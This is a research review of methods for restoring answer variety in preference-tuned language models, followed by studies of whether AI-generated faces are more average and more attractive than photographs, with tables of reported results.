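Slocum and colleagues' method, soft preference learning, flattens the distribution of whole answers. The ordinary KL penalty can be split into two parts:

−β × KL = β × entropy − β × cross-entropy.

Entropy, as before, measures spread, and cross-entropy measures how improbable the tuned model's answers are under the starting model. Soft preference learning gives the entropy its own weight, here called λ, and the ideal tuned probability becomes

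start(y)^(β/λ) × e^(R(y)/λ) / Z.

This distribution is the ordinary ideal one raised to the power β/λ and rescaled, which is equivalent to applying a temperature of λ/β to whole answers. Unlike token-level temperature, it keeps whole answers in their original order of probability, so the best ones remain the most likely.

In the earlier example of a 60/40 split among raters, with β = 0.1, a model with ordinary training (λ = 0.1) gives the majority's choice 98% of the time. That falls to 88% with λ = 0.2 and to 60%, matching the raters, with λ = 1. Separate weights also let the model keep learning. An answer that started at 1% and won 80% of comparisons rose only to 4% in the earlier example, where both weights were 1. With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, it would rise to 72%.

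Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B models with soft preference learning and compared them with models trained with DPO. For chat, they paired each of three quality measures with each of three variety measures. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings. In six of the nine, it also beat every sampling method tested.

The benefit on mathematics problems depended on their difficulty. With 128 attempts at each of the hardest school problems, soft preference learning scored 10% higher than ordinary DPO and 4% higher than DPO with a raised temperature. It matched ordinary DPO's 128-attempt result in 84 attempts. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best. Very large values of λ also lowered the quality of chat answers, though most remained intelligible.

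These results fit the theory that preference training amplifies majorities. They would also fit typicality bias as the cause, because the method flattens the distribution regardless of what sharpened it.

### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues counter drift during training with inverse probability scaling. As in their grid experiment, they divide each answer's reward by that answer's share of the sampled group. Suppose a group contains 12 copies of correct answer A and 4 of correct answer B. Ordinary GRPO would not favor either answer, because both get the same reward. With scaling, each A gets a reward of 1/0.75 = 1.33 and each B gets 1/0.25 = 4. The average reward is 2, so training makes A less common and B more common until they are equally common.

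Without a KL penalty, the method trains a model to produce each answer in proportion to its reward. Sinha and colleagues tested it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with a known list of correct solutions, and measured the share of solutions each trained model found. The comparison included FlowRL, another method meant to preserve variety.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
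| Causal diagrams | 16% | 13% | 44% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 32% | 27% | 90% |
| Logical rules for genetic data | 10% | 11% | 61% |

These gains are much larger than MARA's, but they were measured on different tasks. They support the explanation that common answers crowd out rare ones during training. However, scaling also changes the target from the starting model's proportions to the rewards' proportions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of drift.

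The drug-design results are harder to interpret. In Sinha and colleagues' ALL-AMIDE test, inverse probability scaling found 1,478 suitable molecules in 5,000 evaluations, while REINVENT found about one. In GX-Chen and colleagues' ALL-AMIDE test, REINVENT needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find 100. The two setups must have differed, and Sinha and colleagues' baseline may have been unusually weak.

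The method also requires a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. This is easy for puzzles but hard for stories, where almost every text would count as unique. The method is also sensitive to its settings. On the causal diagrams, the recovery rate was 18% with groups of 4 answers and between 33% and 44% with groups of 16, depending on the limit placed on the scaling.

### Mode-conditioned reinforcement learning

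A more direct approach is to reward the model for giving different answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) does this with MODA (mode-conditioned diversity alignment), in which one model answers each prompt under six instructions, from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The roles have no descriptions, so any differences between them must come from training.

A reward model scores the six new answers to each prompt. The researchers set a minimum quality for each prompt by scoring five answers from the starting model. A new answer that meets this minimum earns a bonus based on how much its meaning differs from the most similar of the other five new answers. Penalties discourage tricks such as padding the text or switching languages. A user who wants one ordinary answer leaves out the role.

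After training, Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades in 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", up from 18 before. On open-ended requests from the collection used in *Artificial Hivemind*, the average difference in meaning between answers rose from 0.13 to 0.48, compared with 0.27 for DivPO, a version of DPO that favours rare good answers. The model's average score on seven standard ability tests also rose, from 63% to 73%. But variety hardly changed on a test that asked for plausible future research papers.

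These ability tests used the model without roles, so they don't show whether its varied answers to the open-ended requests were good. With reasoning turned on, the average difference in meaning on those requests reached 0.91, about what one would expect from answers to unrelated prompts. On NoveltyBench, a separate test of variety, the quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.4. MODA trained on another model, GLM-4-9B, also lost quality on this test, partly because it added needless introductions that the reward model didn't penalise.

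Adding role numbers to the untrained model's prompts wasn't enough. After training, the model's answers differed in meaning 77% more than they did with role numbers alone. Training for difference without checking quality produced the most variety, but accuracy collapsed when the model answered in its roles.

Varied answers can still share a new pattern. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times it was asked for a well-received book. The answers from the six roles included that book and five others, but four of the six titles contained "night": *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

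### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling needs only a new prompt. The user asks for five jokes with a probability for each, instead of one joke. The user can also ask for unusual answers, for example by requiring each probability to be below 0.10.

Zhang and colleagues reason that a tuned model gives the most typical response to a prompt. When asked "Tell me a joke about coffee", it gives one familiar joke, but when asked for several jokes with probabilities, it gives a small distribution that may resemble the one the base model learned.

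The tests covered ten models: two each from the GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Claude families, plus Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-235B, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. In poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety in meaning as ordinary prompts. The larger GPT and Gemini models gained more variety than the smaller ones. The basic version of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, particularly in the smaller models.

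The claim that verbalized sampling recovers 66.8% of a base model's diversity comes from one experiment, which compared Tülu 3 70B after DPO with its base model on continuing poems. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. After DPO, the model scored 10.8% with ordinary prompts (23.8% of the base model's score) and about 30% with verbalized sampling (66.8%).

Asking for a plain list already increases variety, so it is unclear how much the probabilities add. People rated how different the two answers in each pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

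| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. For stories, nearly all of it came from adding probabilities.

The prompt's success is weak evidence for typicality bias, because a model with its earlier answers in context can avoid repeating them, whatever made its first answer so predictable.

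### Independent tests

Tests of verbalized sampling in 2026 had mixed results. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) used a multi-turn version to write test cases for AI agents. This produced more varied cases than a single request, especially with the most capable models, but the comparison changed both the prompt and the number of turns. *DIVERGE* (2026) found that simply adding prompts for diversity to a system that answers from retrieved documents worked poorly.

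*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) combined verbalized sampling, a prompting method, with restoring the base model's original weights in some layers. Across three model families, the combination gave more varied correct answers than the prompt alone, so the prompt had not recovered all the available variety.

Geng and colleagues found that asking a model for a plain list of answers often produced more variety than verbalized sampling and the other existing methods. They tested several open models as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, and counted only answers that scored above 95% of the average quality of ordinary answers. They suggest that plain lists did well because they tuned the length of the lists and generated up to 512 answers per prompt, far more than earlier studies. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, also found that asking for as many answers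 as possible at once produced more variety than asking for one or two at a time.

Geng and colleagues' method, Gacha Decoding, leaves the random choices to an outside program. For a story, the model first lists decisions to make, such as the setting and the main character. It then suggests several options for the first decision, and the program picks one at random. For each later decision, the model suggests options that fit the choices already made. With five options at each of four decisions, there are 625 possible plans.

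On open-ended requests to Claude Opus 4.8, about 55 Gacha answers covered as wide a range as 256 answers from plain lists, and about 12 matched 256 from verbalized sampling. Gacha increased variety even when the model always chose its most likely token. This fits Jang and colleagues' finding that a model can describe a distribution without being able to sample from it. The model can still produce many of the missing answers, but it lacks a way to choose among them at random.

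### Do the stated probabilities match anything?

Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over the 50 US states and averaged the stated probabilities over ten trials. The averages were close to the relative frequencies of the states' names in RedPajama, a large collection of training text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. Those frequencies reflect how often people write about each state, and not necessarily anything else about it.

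In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models how likely travellers were to choose each of 300 American airports. Each model ranked much the same airports highest when asked again. But Llama models of different sizes rarely produced the same top five, and switching between sizes changed the distribution more than changing the traveller or the season did. Distributions that differ this much can't all be accurate, though the study didn't compare them with real travel data.

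Jokes and stories have no complete list of possible answers that the probabilities could apply to, but the probabilities can still be useful as an instruction. Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the maximum probability in the prompt made the answers more varied, and this effect doesn't require the probabilities to be accurate.

### Choosing what counts as good

For every method, someone must decide which answers are good enough and how often each should appear. Suppose a starting model gives answer A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and their rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. With β = 0.1, the training methods have very different target distributions.

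| Training method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference training | 84% | 16% | under 0.01% |
| Soft preference learning, λ = 0.2 | 70% | 30% | 0.3% |
| MARA, threshold 0.8 | 50% | 50% | under 0.01% |
| MARA, threshold 0.95 | 84% | 16% | under 0.01% |
| Inverse probability scaling, no KL penalty | 50% | 45% | 5% |

Raising MARA's threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 removes its effect, because B no longer counts as good. Inverse probability scaling gives C 5% of the output, which is a fault if C is a factual error but may be desirable if C is an unpopular opinion. The reward alone doesn't distinguish the two. With 100 different answers like C, together they would make up 84% of the output.

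The right spread of answers depends on the purpose. Skobelev and colleagues' fine-tuning uses human answers as the standard, which suits a simulated survey but not a factual question that most people get wrong. "Name a US state" has several reasonable targets. A geography quiz might need each state to come up 2% of the time, while a simulation of where Americans live should name California far more often than Wyoming.

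## Whether generated faces are more average than real ones

Psychologists have found that people tend to like averaged faces. Some researchers now suggest that generated faces look attractive and convincing because they are unusually average.

### Composite faces

In the late 1870s, Francis Galton exposed portraits of several people onto one photographic plate. He was looking for the typical face of groups such as criminals, but he noticed the composites were better looking than the people in them.

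In *Attractive Faces Are Only Average* (1990), Judith Langlois and Lori Roggman used a computer to test whether averaging faces makes them more attractive. They turned photographs of students into grids of grey values, lined up the eyes and mouths, and averaged the values at each point to make composites of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 faces. In three samples of men and three of women, adults found the composites more attractive than almost all the individual faces, and the ratings rose with the number of faces in the composite.

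Adding faces brings a composite closer to the population average. If the faces are a random sample, a composite of n faces is typically 1/√n times as far from that average as a single face is.

| Faces in the composite | Typical distance from the average (single face = 1) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.18 |

Langlois and Roggman thought evolution might favour a taste for average features, and that the mind might prefer typical members of any category. The second idea explains more. *Beauty-in-averageness and its contextual modulations* (Ryali and Yu, 2018) notes that people also prefer typical dogs, fish and watches, which have nothing to do with choosing a healthy mate.

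### Objections to the averageness effect

Averaging removes spots and wrinkles, so raters may have liked the composites for their smooth skin. But Ryali and Yu cite experiments in which researchers distorted faces, moving the features without blending anyone's skin. Faces became more attractive when distorted towards the population average and less attractive when distorted away from it.

Ordinary photographs show the effect too. *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder* (López and Triesch, 2026) located 468 landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes, in 597 photographs of real people and compared each face with the average of the other faces of the same gender and ethnicity. Faces closer to the average tended to be more attractive, with a correlation of 0.27.

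Symmetry might also explain why people find composite faces attractive. Averaging evens out features such as noses that bend to the left or right, so a composite is more symmetrical than the faces in it. Gillian Rhodes and colleagues separated the two properties in 1999 and found that averageness and symmetry each contributed to attractiveness.

In 1994, David Perrett and colleagues reported a result that is harder to reconcile with the title "Attractive Faces Are Only Average". They made one composite from the faces of 60 women and another from the 15 of them whom raters had found most attractive. Raters preferred the composite of 15. When the researchers exaggerated the differences in shape between the two composites by 50%, raters liked the result even more, although it was further from the average.

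López and Triesch found something similar. A correlation of 0.27 means closeness to the average accounts for only about 7% of the variation in attractiveness. They also trained variational autoencoders on faces, without any attractiveness ratings, and looked for the direction in the networks' codes that best predicted attractiveness. For faces not used in the search, position along this direction had a correlation of about 0.53 with the ratings, accounting for about 28% of the variation. Average faces are more attractive than most, but the most attractive faces differ from the average in particular ways.

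### Blends that lose the advantage

The advantage of blended faces also depends on who is looking. In an experiment that Ryali and Yu describe, people in the Netherlands and New Zealand rated blends of celebrities who were famous in only one of the two countries. Raters preferred the original faces when they recognised the celebrities and the blends when they didn't. In another experiment, people who sorted faces as Asian or Caucasian before rating their attractiveness found mixed-race blends less attractive than single-race ones.

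Ryali and Yu explain both results by typicality, which they measure as the logarithm of a face's probability. Across all features, real faces form roughly one peak, so a blend of two faces usually has a higher probability than either of them. But sorting faces by race directs attention to the few features that distinguish the groups. On those features the distribution has two peaks, and a mixed-race blend falls in the gap between them. A blend of two recognisable faces is atypical in the same way, because it resembles neither person.

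A face is average or unusual only relative to a particular group and on particular features, so any claim about how average generated faces are has to specify both.

### Face-space theory

Most of this research relies on face-space theory, which the psychologist Tim Valentine set out in 1991. In this theory, each face is a point in a space with many dimensions, one for each way faces differ. The average face is at the centre, and distinctive faces are further out.

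Distinctive faces have few neighbours, so people remember them easily. Faces near the centre seem familiar but are easy to confuse with one another. People also classify these typical faces as faces more quickly than distinctive ones (Prunty, 2024).

Most faces are near the average on any one feature, but few are near it on every feature at once. The common description of the theory, that most faces cluster around the centre, is therefore true only of individual features. Ryali and Yu represent faces with 60 features. If each feature follows an independent bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a face's squared distance from the centre averages 60, so a typical distance is about √60, or 7.7, and almost no face is closer than 5.

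The perfectly average face is therefore the most probable single point, but a program that sampled faithfully from real faces would almost never produce it. Its faces would be just as far from the centre as real ones. If generated faces are closer, the cause must lie in the training data, the training or the sampling.

### AI hyperrealism

Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) used face-space theory in *AI Hyperrealism* to explain why some generated faces look more real than photographs. They showed 124 white Americans white faces, some photographed and some generated by StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN. Participants judged 65.9% of the generated faces to be human, compared with 51.1% of the real ones. Four of the five faces most often judged human were generated.

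The effect did not extend to other groups. Miller and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, in which participants judged 69.5% of generated white faces to be human, compared with 52.2% of real ones. For non-white faces, the figures were 50.5% for generated faces and 51.3% for real ones. About 69% of StyleGAN2's training faces were white, and Miller and colleagues proposed that this made its white faces especially average and therefore especially convincing.

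To find out what misled people, the researchers had 610 new participants each rate the faces on one of 14 attributes, such as symmetry or how familiar a face looked, without knowing that some faces were generated. They then compared how each attribute differed between real and generated faces with how it related to the first group's judgements.

| Attribute | Generated faces, compared with real ones | How it affected judgements |
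|---|---|---|
| Proportional | More | Misled people |
| Familiar | More | Misled people |
| Memorable | Less | Misled people |
| Attractive | More | Helped people |
| Symmetrical | More | Helped people |
| Distinctive | Less | No significant effect |

People relied most on proportions, taking well-proportioned features as a sign of a real person, but these features were more common in the generated faces. StyleGAN2's white faces also looked more average than real ones, as the theory predicted. People didn't use this cue, however, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that looking average made the faces convincing. Averageness may still have had an indirect effect, because the theory relates it to familiarity and memorability.

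A computer classifier that used the ratings for all 14 attributes was 94% accurate at distinguishing generated faces from real ones.

### Do generators average pixels?

Calling generated faces average can mean that the generator averages pixels, that its faces lie close to the centre of face-space, or that viewers see them as average. Each could be true without the others.

In The Martlet's *New study contributed to by UVic Different Minds Lab successfully trains humans*, the psychologist Jim Tanaka points out that a composite face becomes more attractive as more faces are blended into it, and compares this with generators that learn from huge collections of faces. But StyleGAN2 and diffusion models don't blend stored photographs, and their faces don't have the blur of a conditional mean. Pixel averages of thousands of people would also all look nearly the same.

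### Are generated faces close to the centre?

The second claim, about measurements, is easy to confuse with a claim about variety. In *AI-generated faces show lower morphological diversity than real faces do*, Boudníková and Kleisner (2024) compared photographs of 197 Czech men with 100 men's faces from OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and 100 from StyleGAN2. They marked 72 landmarks on each face and used Procrustes analysis to remove differences in position, size and rotation. The generated faces were more symmetrical and varied less in shape. Their shape variance was 64% lower than the real men's for DALL·E 2 and 56% lower for StyleGAN2.

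Boudníková and Kleisner infer from this that the generated faces were more average, but this doesn't follow. A generator could draw nearly identical faces that were all far from the real average:

average squared distance from the real average = variance of the generated faces + squared distance between the two averages.

The variance in shape was 0.0029 for the 200 generated faces and 0.0040 for the real Czech men. But the average generated face differed from the average Czech face, and this difference accounted for about 10% of all the variation in shape, which corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0015. Adding this to the variance gives the generated faces an estimated mean squared distance of roughly 0.0044 from the Czech average, slightly more than the Czech men's 0.0040.

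The comparison may also exaggerate how uniform the generators are. All the DALL·E 2 faces came from one prompt, for an ID photo of a European man, and a panel removed generated faces whose age or expression fell outside the range of the real ones.

Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, measured distance from the real average directly. They used 400 photographs, 400 faces from StyleGAN2 and 400 from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model. Each set had 50 faces for every combination of two genders and four racial groups (Black, East Asian, South Asian and white). They proceeded as follows:

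1. Software located 478 landmarks in three dimensions on each face.
2. Procrustes analysis aligned all the faces.
3. The researchers averaged the real faces in each of the eight groups to make eight prototypes.
4. They measured each face's distance from the prototype for its own group, as the square root of the summed squared distances between matching landmarks.

| Source | Average distance from the prototype | Standard deviation |
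|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.053 | 0.014 |
| StyleGAN2 | 0.046 | 0.013 |
| Adobe Firefly | 0.047 | 0.011 |

The generated faces were 11–13% closer to their prototypes than the real ones were, too large a difference to be chance, but the two sets overlapped a lot. If the distances follow bell curves, a random generated face is closer to its prototype than a random real face is to its own about 63% of the time. The most average of all 1,200 faces belonged to a real white man, and the least average was a Firefly image of an East Asian man.

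The method slightly understates the difference because each real face helped form the prototype it was compared with. With 50 faces per group, this makes the real faces' distances about 2% too small relative to those of new faces. However, researchers had screened the generated images for obvious faults. If faulty images also tend to have unusual proportions, this screening made the remaining faces more average.

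Ivory and Nightingale suggest that truncation, which moves StyleGAN's output towards an average face, may explain the GAN result. Diffusion models don't use truncation, so it can't explain Firefly's result, yet the two generators' distances did not differ significantly. Guidance and training data are both possible causes of Firefly's result. The photographs came from StyleGAN2's training set, but Firefly was trained on stock and openly licensed images, whose faces may already be closer to the average.

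Face-recognition networks give a similar result. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which James Dunn and colleagues used such networks to build a face-space of 100 real and 100 generated white faces. The generated faces were mostly closer to the centre than the real ones. These networks can also respond to skin and colouring, which landmarks leave out.

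Some generators narrow the range of faces only slightly. *FaceKit* (2026) compared 4,559 generated faces of people with rare diseases with the 4,559 photographs used to train the generator. It compared the variance of 120 facial measurements within each of 50 patient groups. The generated faces had lower variance in 58% of these comparisons, and the median ratio of generated to real variance was 0.94, which means a standard deviation about 3% smaller. The generator was built to imitate particular groups of photographs and was tested against those same photographs, so the small loss is weak evidence of what a general-purpose generator does with a short prompt.

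The loss of variety also differs between groups. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) used face-recognition systems to find near-duplicates among generated people. With the generator Z-Image-Turbo, 70% of the West African faces and 26% of the Northern European faces were near-duplicates. With another generator, Qwen, the increase in similarity over real faces was about twice as large for non-white groups as for white groups. With FLUX.2 [klein], the increase was about the same for both, although its faces were more alike overall.

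This doesn't necessarily contradict the proposal by Miller and colleagues that white faces should be the most average because they are the most common in the training data. Faces can be alike without being close to the real average for their group, as the Czech comparison showed. The generators also differ, so the two results don't settle which groups get the more average faces.

If generated faces are more alike than real ones, they should be harder to tell apart in memory. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, found that they were. Participants saw a set of faces and later had to pick the one they had seen from each of a series of pairs. They were right 74.8% of the time when both faces were real and 65.5% when both were generated.

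Overall, however, participants recognised generated faces more often than real ones (72.9% against 66.6%). This advantage came from the mixed pairs, where participants picked the generated face 80% of the time when it was correct, but also 42% of the time when it was wrong. They seem to have favoured generated faces whether or not they had seen them, which fits the idea that such faces feel familiar.

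### Do people see generated faces as average?

Miller and colleagues found that people rated StyleGAN2's white faces as more average than real ones. Firefly's faces, however, seemed slightly more distinctive than real ones in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 172 people rated how much each of 20 real and 20 Firefly faces would stand out in a crowd, on a scale from 1 to 5. The Firefly faces scored 3.18 and the real ones 3.05.

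There was no hyperrealism either. Participants classified about 74% of the real faces as real, but only 43% of the generated ones. They had seen labelled examples beforehand, and they rated each face just after deciding whether it was real. Some faces may have seemed distinctive because they looked artificial to them. The raters in the StyleGAN2 experiment didn't know that any faces were generated, so the two sets of ratings aren't fully comparable.

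Still, Firefly's faces were more average than real ones when measured by landmarks, but looked less average in this smaller sample. Landmarks record only the shape of the face. Skin, lighting, hair and expression can make a well-proportioned face stand out, and attention to smooth skin was the attribute that best predicted correct answers in this experiment.

Ivory and Nightingale also tested whether measured averageness makes a face more convincing. They compared the averageness of each of their 1,200 faces with the share of people who had correctly classified it as real or generated. None of the 24 combinations of source, gender and race showed a statistically significant trend.

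Averageness may still be weakly linked to how people judge faces. In all eight groups of StyleGAN2 faces, people were less accurate when the face was more average, by about three percentage points per standard deviation. If the direction in each group were a coin toss, all eight would agree only about once in 128 tries. But StyleGAN2's faces were only about half a standard deviation more average than the photographs, which would shift judgements by about 1.5 percentage points, compared with the 15-point gap that Miller and colleagues found.

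Averageness was more closely related to trust. More average faces seemed more trustworthy in 10 of the 24 combinations and less trustworthy in one, real East Asian men. The largest effect was for StyleGAN2's white women, whose trust ratings rose by 0.66 points on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation of averageness. The effect wasn't significant in most groups, so averageness can't explain in general why people trust generated faces.

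Some people do seem to notice averageness. Dunn and colleagues tested 36 "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering faces, and 89 other people. According to Dolan, the super-recognisers were more likely to call a face generated when it was close to the centre of face-space. They were right 57.3% of the time, compared with 50.7% for the others. The others relied more on apparent age and tended to assume that older faces were real. Amy Dawel, one of the researchers, describes the most advanced generated faces as "unusually average" in Gilbert (2026), *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*.

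### Six perceptual markers

Training might help people who overlook or misread these differences. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) based their training on six qualities that earlier work had linked to generated faces. As Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* summarises them, generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and less expressive, distinctive and memorable.

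Participants saw faces labeled as human or generated and rated each one on the six qualities. The researchers didn't tell them how to use the ratings. All 45 participants improved on a test with new faces, and average accuracy nearly doubled. A control study ruled out practice with the test as the cause, and a Canadian team repeated the result online.

MacLaurin, in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, puts the improvement at nearly 30 per cent in under an hour. If that means percentage points, accuracy must have started between about 30% and 40%, since it nearly doubled. That is worse than guessing, which we would expect if the generated faces looked more real than the photographs.

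The result shows that people can learn to distinguish these faces by their general appearance, without looking for extra fingers or mismatched earrings. It is weaker evidence about averageness, because only distinctiveness measures that directly, and participants could have learned other differences from the labelled examples while rating them.

The training also used only StyleGAN faces. According to Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), the team still has to find out whether the training works for other generators. Firefly would be a demanding test because viewers find its faces more distinctive than real ones, so people who learned to treat less distinctive faces as generated could be wrong more often.

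## Why generated faces are more attractive than photographs

Generated faces are only slightly closer to the average than real ones, at least in shape, but people find them much more attractive. Alvero and colleagues measured this difference in 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026, and tested whether seeing such faces changes how people judge real job applicants.

### An audit of 27 generators

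The prompts had the form "Generate an image of a [demographic] [sex] [career]", followed by a request for the person to face the camera, and never mentioned looks. Each generator made five images for every combination of 14 racial, ethnic and national groups, two sexes and eight occupations, which came to 1,120 images. Further prompts left out one of the three terms, bringing the total to 51,300 faces.

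Alvero and colleagues scored these faces and 89,435 photographs of real people with three neural networks that predict attractiveness. SCUT learned from ratings by people in China, MEBeauty from ratings of a multi-ethnic collection of faces, and CelebA/SwinFace from labels on celebrity photographs. Averaged across generators, the generated faces scored 1.23 standard deviations above the photographs on SCUT, 0.94 on MEBeauty and 0.43 on CelebA/SwinFace. If the scores follow bell curves, a random generated face outscores a random photograph about 81%, 75% and 62% of the time, respectively.

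The size of the attractiveness gap depends on which photographs the generated faces are compared with. Most of the photographs came from one collection, FairFace. The gap was 1.98 on SCUT and 1.08 on MEBeauty when the comparison used the standardised portraits in the Chicago Face Database, but it nearly vanished when the comparison used photographs from the MEBeauty collection (0.06 on SCUT and 0.02 on MEBeauty).

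Human ratings gave a more consistent result. 550 American adults rated 1,374 of the images on a scale of 1 to 7. The researchers cropped each image to an oval, so hair, clothing and background can't explain the ratings. The photographs averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with at least ten rated images scored significantly higher, by between 0.34 points (Stable Diffusion 3) and 2.06 points (GPT Image 1.5). Sexual attraction doesn't fully explain the difference, because men attracted to women also rated generated men higher than photographed men, and women attracted to men did the same for generated women.

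Professional fashion models still scored higher than generated faces on average, by 0.85 standard deviations on SCUT and 0.60 on MEBeauty. But 23% of all generated faces, and 37% of those from prompts for women, outscored the median fashion model.

### Are newer generators less biased?

The software and the human raters disagree about whether the gap is shrinking.

| Generator | Average gap on the three automated measures (standard deviations) | Gap in human ratings (points out of 7) |
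|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |
| Nano Banana Pro | −0.52 | 0.37 |

Midjourney's gap more than halved in two releases by the automated measures but grew by the human ratings, and the increase in the human ratings from v6 to v8 is too large to be chance. OpenAI's gap shrank slightly by the human ratings, but that could be chance.

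Human ratings are a better guide than automated scores to what people find attractive. The automated scores correlate only moderately with human ratings (0.48 to 0.61), and SCUT's correlation fell just short of the 0.50 minimum the researchers had set in advance. All three networks were trained on photographs, so they may not detect what makes newer synthetic faces appealing, though Alvero and colleagues didn't test this.

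### The racial ordering

Faces generated from prompts for White people rank first for attractiveness on one automated measure, SCUT, while faces from prompts for Koreans rank first on another, MEBeauty. But on all three automated measures, faces from prompts for Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian people rank in the bottom three, with those for Nigerians last.

A biased measure alone could produce this ordering, so Alvero and colleagues also scored photographs of real White and Black people. The table shows how many points higher White people scored than Black people, on each measure's scale.

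| Measure | Photographs | Generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| SCUT | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| MEBeauty | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| CelebA/SwinFace | 0.03 | 0.17 |

White faces' lead over Black faces is larger among the generated faces than among the photographs, which suggests that the generators add to it. If the measures gave every White face a fixed bonus, the lead would be the same in both columns. The comparison can't rule out that the same improvement, such as smoother skin, raises a White face's score more than a Black face's. Adjusting for apparent age, skin lightness, fullness of the face, blur and 38 other features left 77% of the lead on SCUT and 99% on MEBeauty.

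People rated generated faces above photographs in all six broad racial and ethnic groups, so the generators flatter every group, though apparently not equally.

### The hiring experiment

In a separate experiment, 570 American adults rated applicants for a customer service job. Everyone saw the same 12 real candidates, mixed with eight other profiles. Those eight had ordinary photographs for one group, retouched versions of the same photographs for a second, and generated faces for a third.

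Participants who saw the generated faces judged the 12 real candidates more harshly. They would have interviewed 72.5% of the candidates, compared with 77.4% in the group that saw ordinary photographs. They rated the candidates about 0.15 points lower for hireability and 0.17 points lower for trustworthiness, on seven-point scales. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

The generated faces also looked more polished than the real ones and came from a different mix of ethnic groups, so the experiment doesn't show that attractiveness caused the difference. The retouching was mild, so its lack of effect doesn't show that a generated face has a stronger effect than an equally attractive photograph. If participants were comparing candidates with the attractive faces, one might expect the effect to grow as they saw more of those faces, but the researchers found no sign of this.

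The eight generated faces the researchers chose were also unusually attractive, with an average rating of 5.75, compared with 5.16 for the highest-rated generator. Ordinary generated faces would probably have a smaller effect, if any.

### What each explanation predicts

At least three explanations could account for the attractiveness of generated faces. Generators might produce faces that are closer to the average than most real faces, which people tend to find attractive. They might reproduce a training set that already contains a disproportionate number of good-looking people. Or preference training might reward attractive faces because raters choose them. If only one of these were the cause, each would predict different results.

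| Explanation | Before preference training | Compared with the training photographs | During preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averageness | More attractive than ordinary photographs | More attractive | No rise |
| Selected training photographs | More attractive than ordinary photographs | Equally attractive | No rise |
| Preference training | No more attractive than ordinary photographs | Equally attractive at first | Attractiveness rises |

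StyleGAN2 is useful for testing the first two explanations, selected photographs and preference training, because its developers trained it only to imitate photographs and its training set, FFHQ, is public. In the audit's supplement, StyleGAN2's faces scored higher than the FFHQ photographs, by 0.45 standard deviations on SCUT and 0.39 on MEBeauty, which neither explanation predicts.

Averageness predicts some of the gap in attractiveness, but probably not all of it. Ivory and Nightingale found that StyleGAN2's faces were about half a standard deviation closer to the average than its training photographs. López and Triesch found a correlation of 0.27 between closeness to the average and attractiveness. Together, these predict a gap of about 0.14 standard deviations (0.5 × 0.27), roughly a third of the gap in the audit. Both studies measured only face shape, so unusually even skin could add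 to the effect. The audit's sample of StyleGAN2 faces was also small, at 211.

The 27 newer generators scored much further above FFHQ, by 1.25 standard deviations on SCUT and 0.87 on MEBeauty. If their faces are about as average in shape as Firefly's, averageness would explain only about a tenth of that gap. But on CelebA/SwinFace, the newer generators scored only 0.09 above FFHQ and 0.46 below StyleGAN2.

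The spread of the scores is also hard to explain by averageness. Pulling faces towards the average should make them more alike in attractiveness, but the generated faces' scores had 1.5 times the variance of the photographs' scores on SCUT and 2.8 times on MEBeauty. But this is weak evidence because it pools different generators and prompts.

### Attractive faces without preference training

Preference training isn't necessary for a large gap, as older diffusion models show. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, had no such training, but its faces scored above photographs by 1.57 standard deviations on SCUT, 1.05 on MEBeauty and 1.12 on CelebA/SwinFace, all higher than the average for the 27 generators. Stable Diffusion 2.1's gaps on the same measures were 1.22, 0.92 and 0.67. The human ratings covered only four images from each model, too few to confirm these results.

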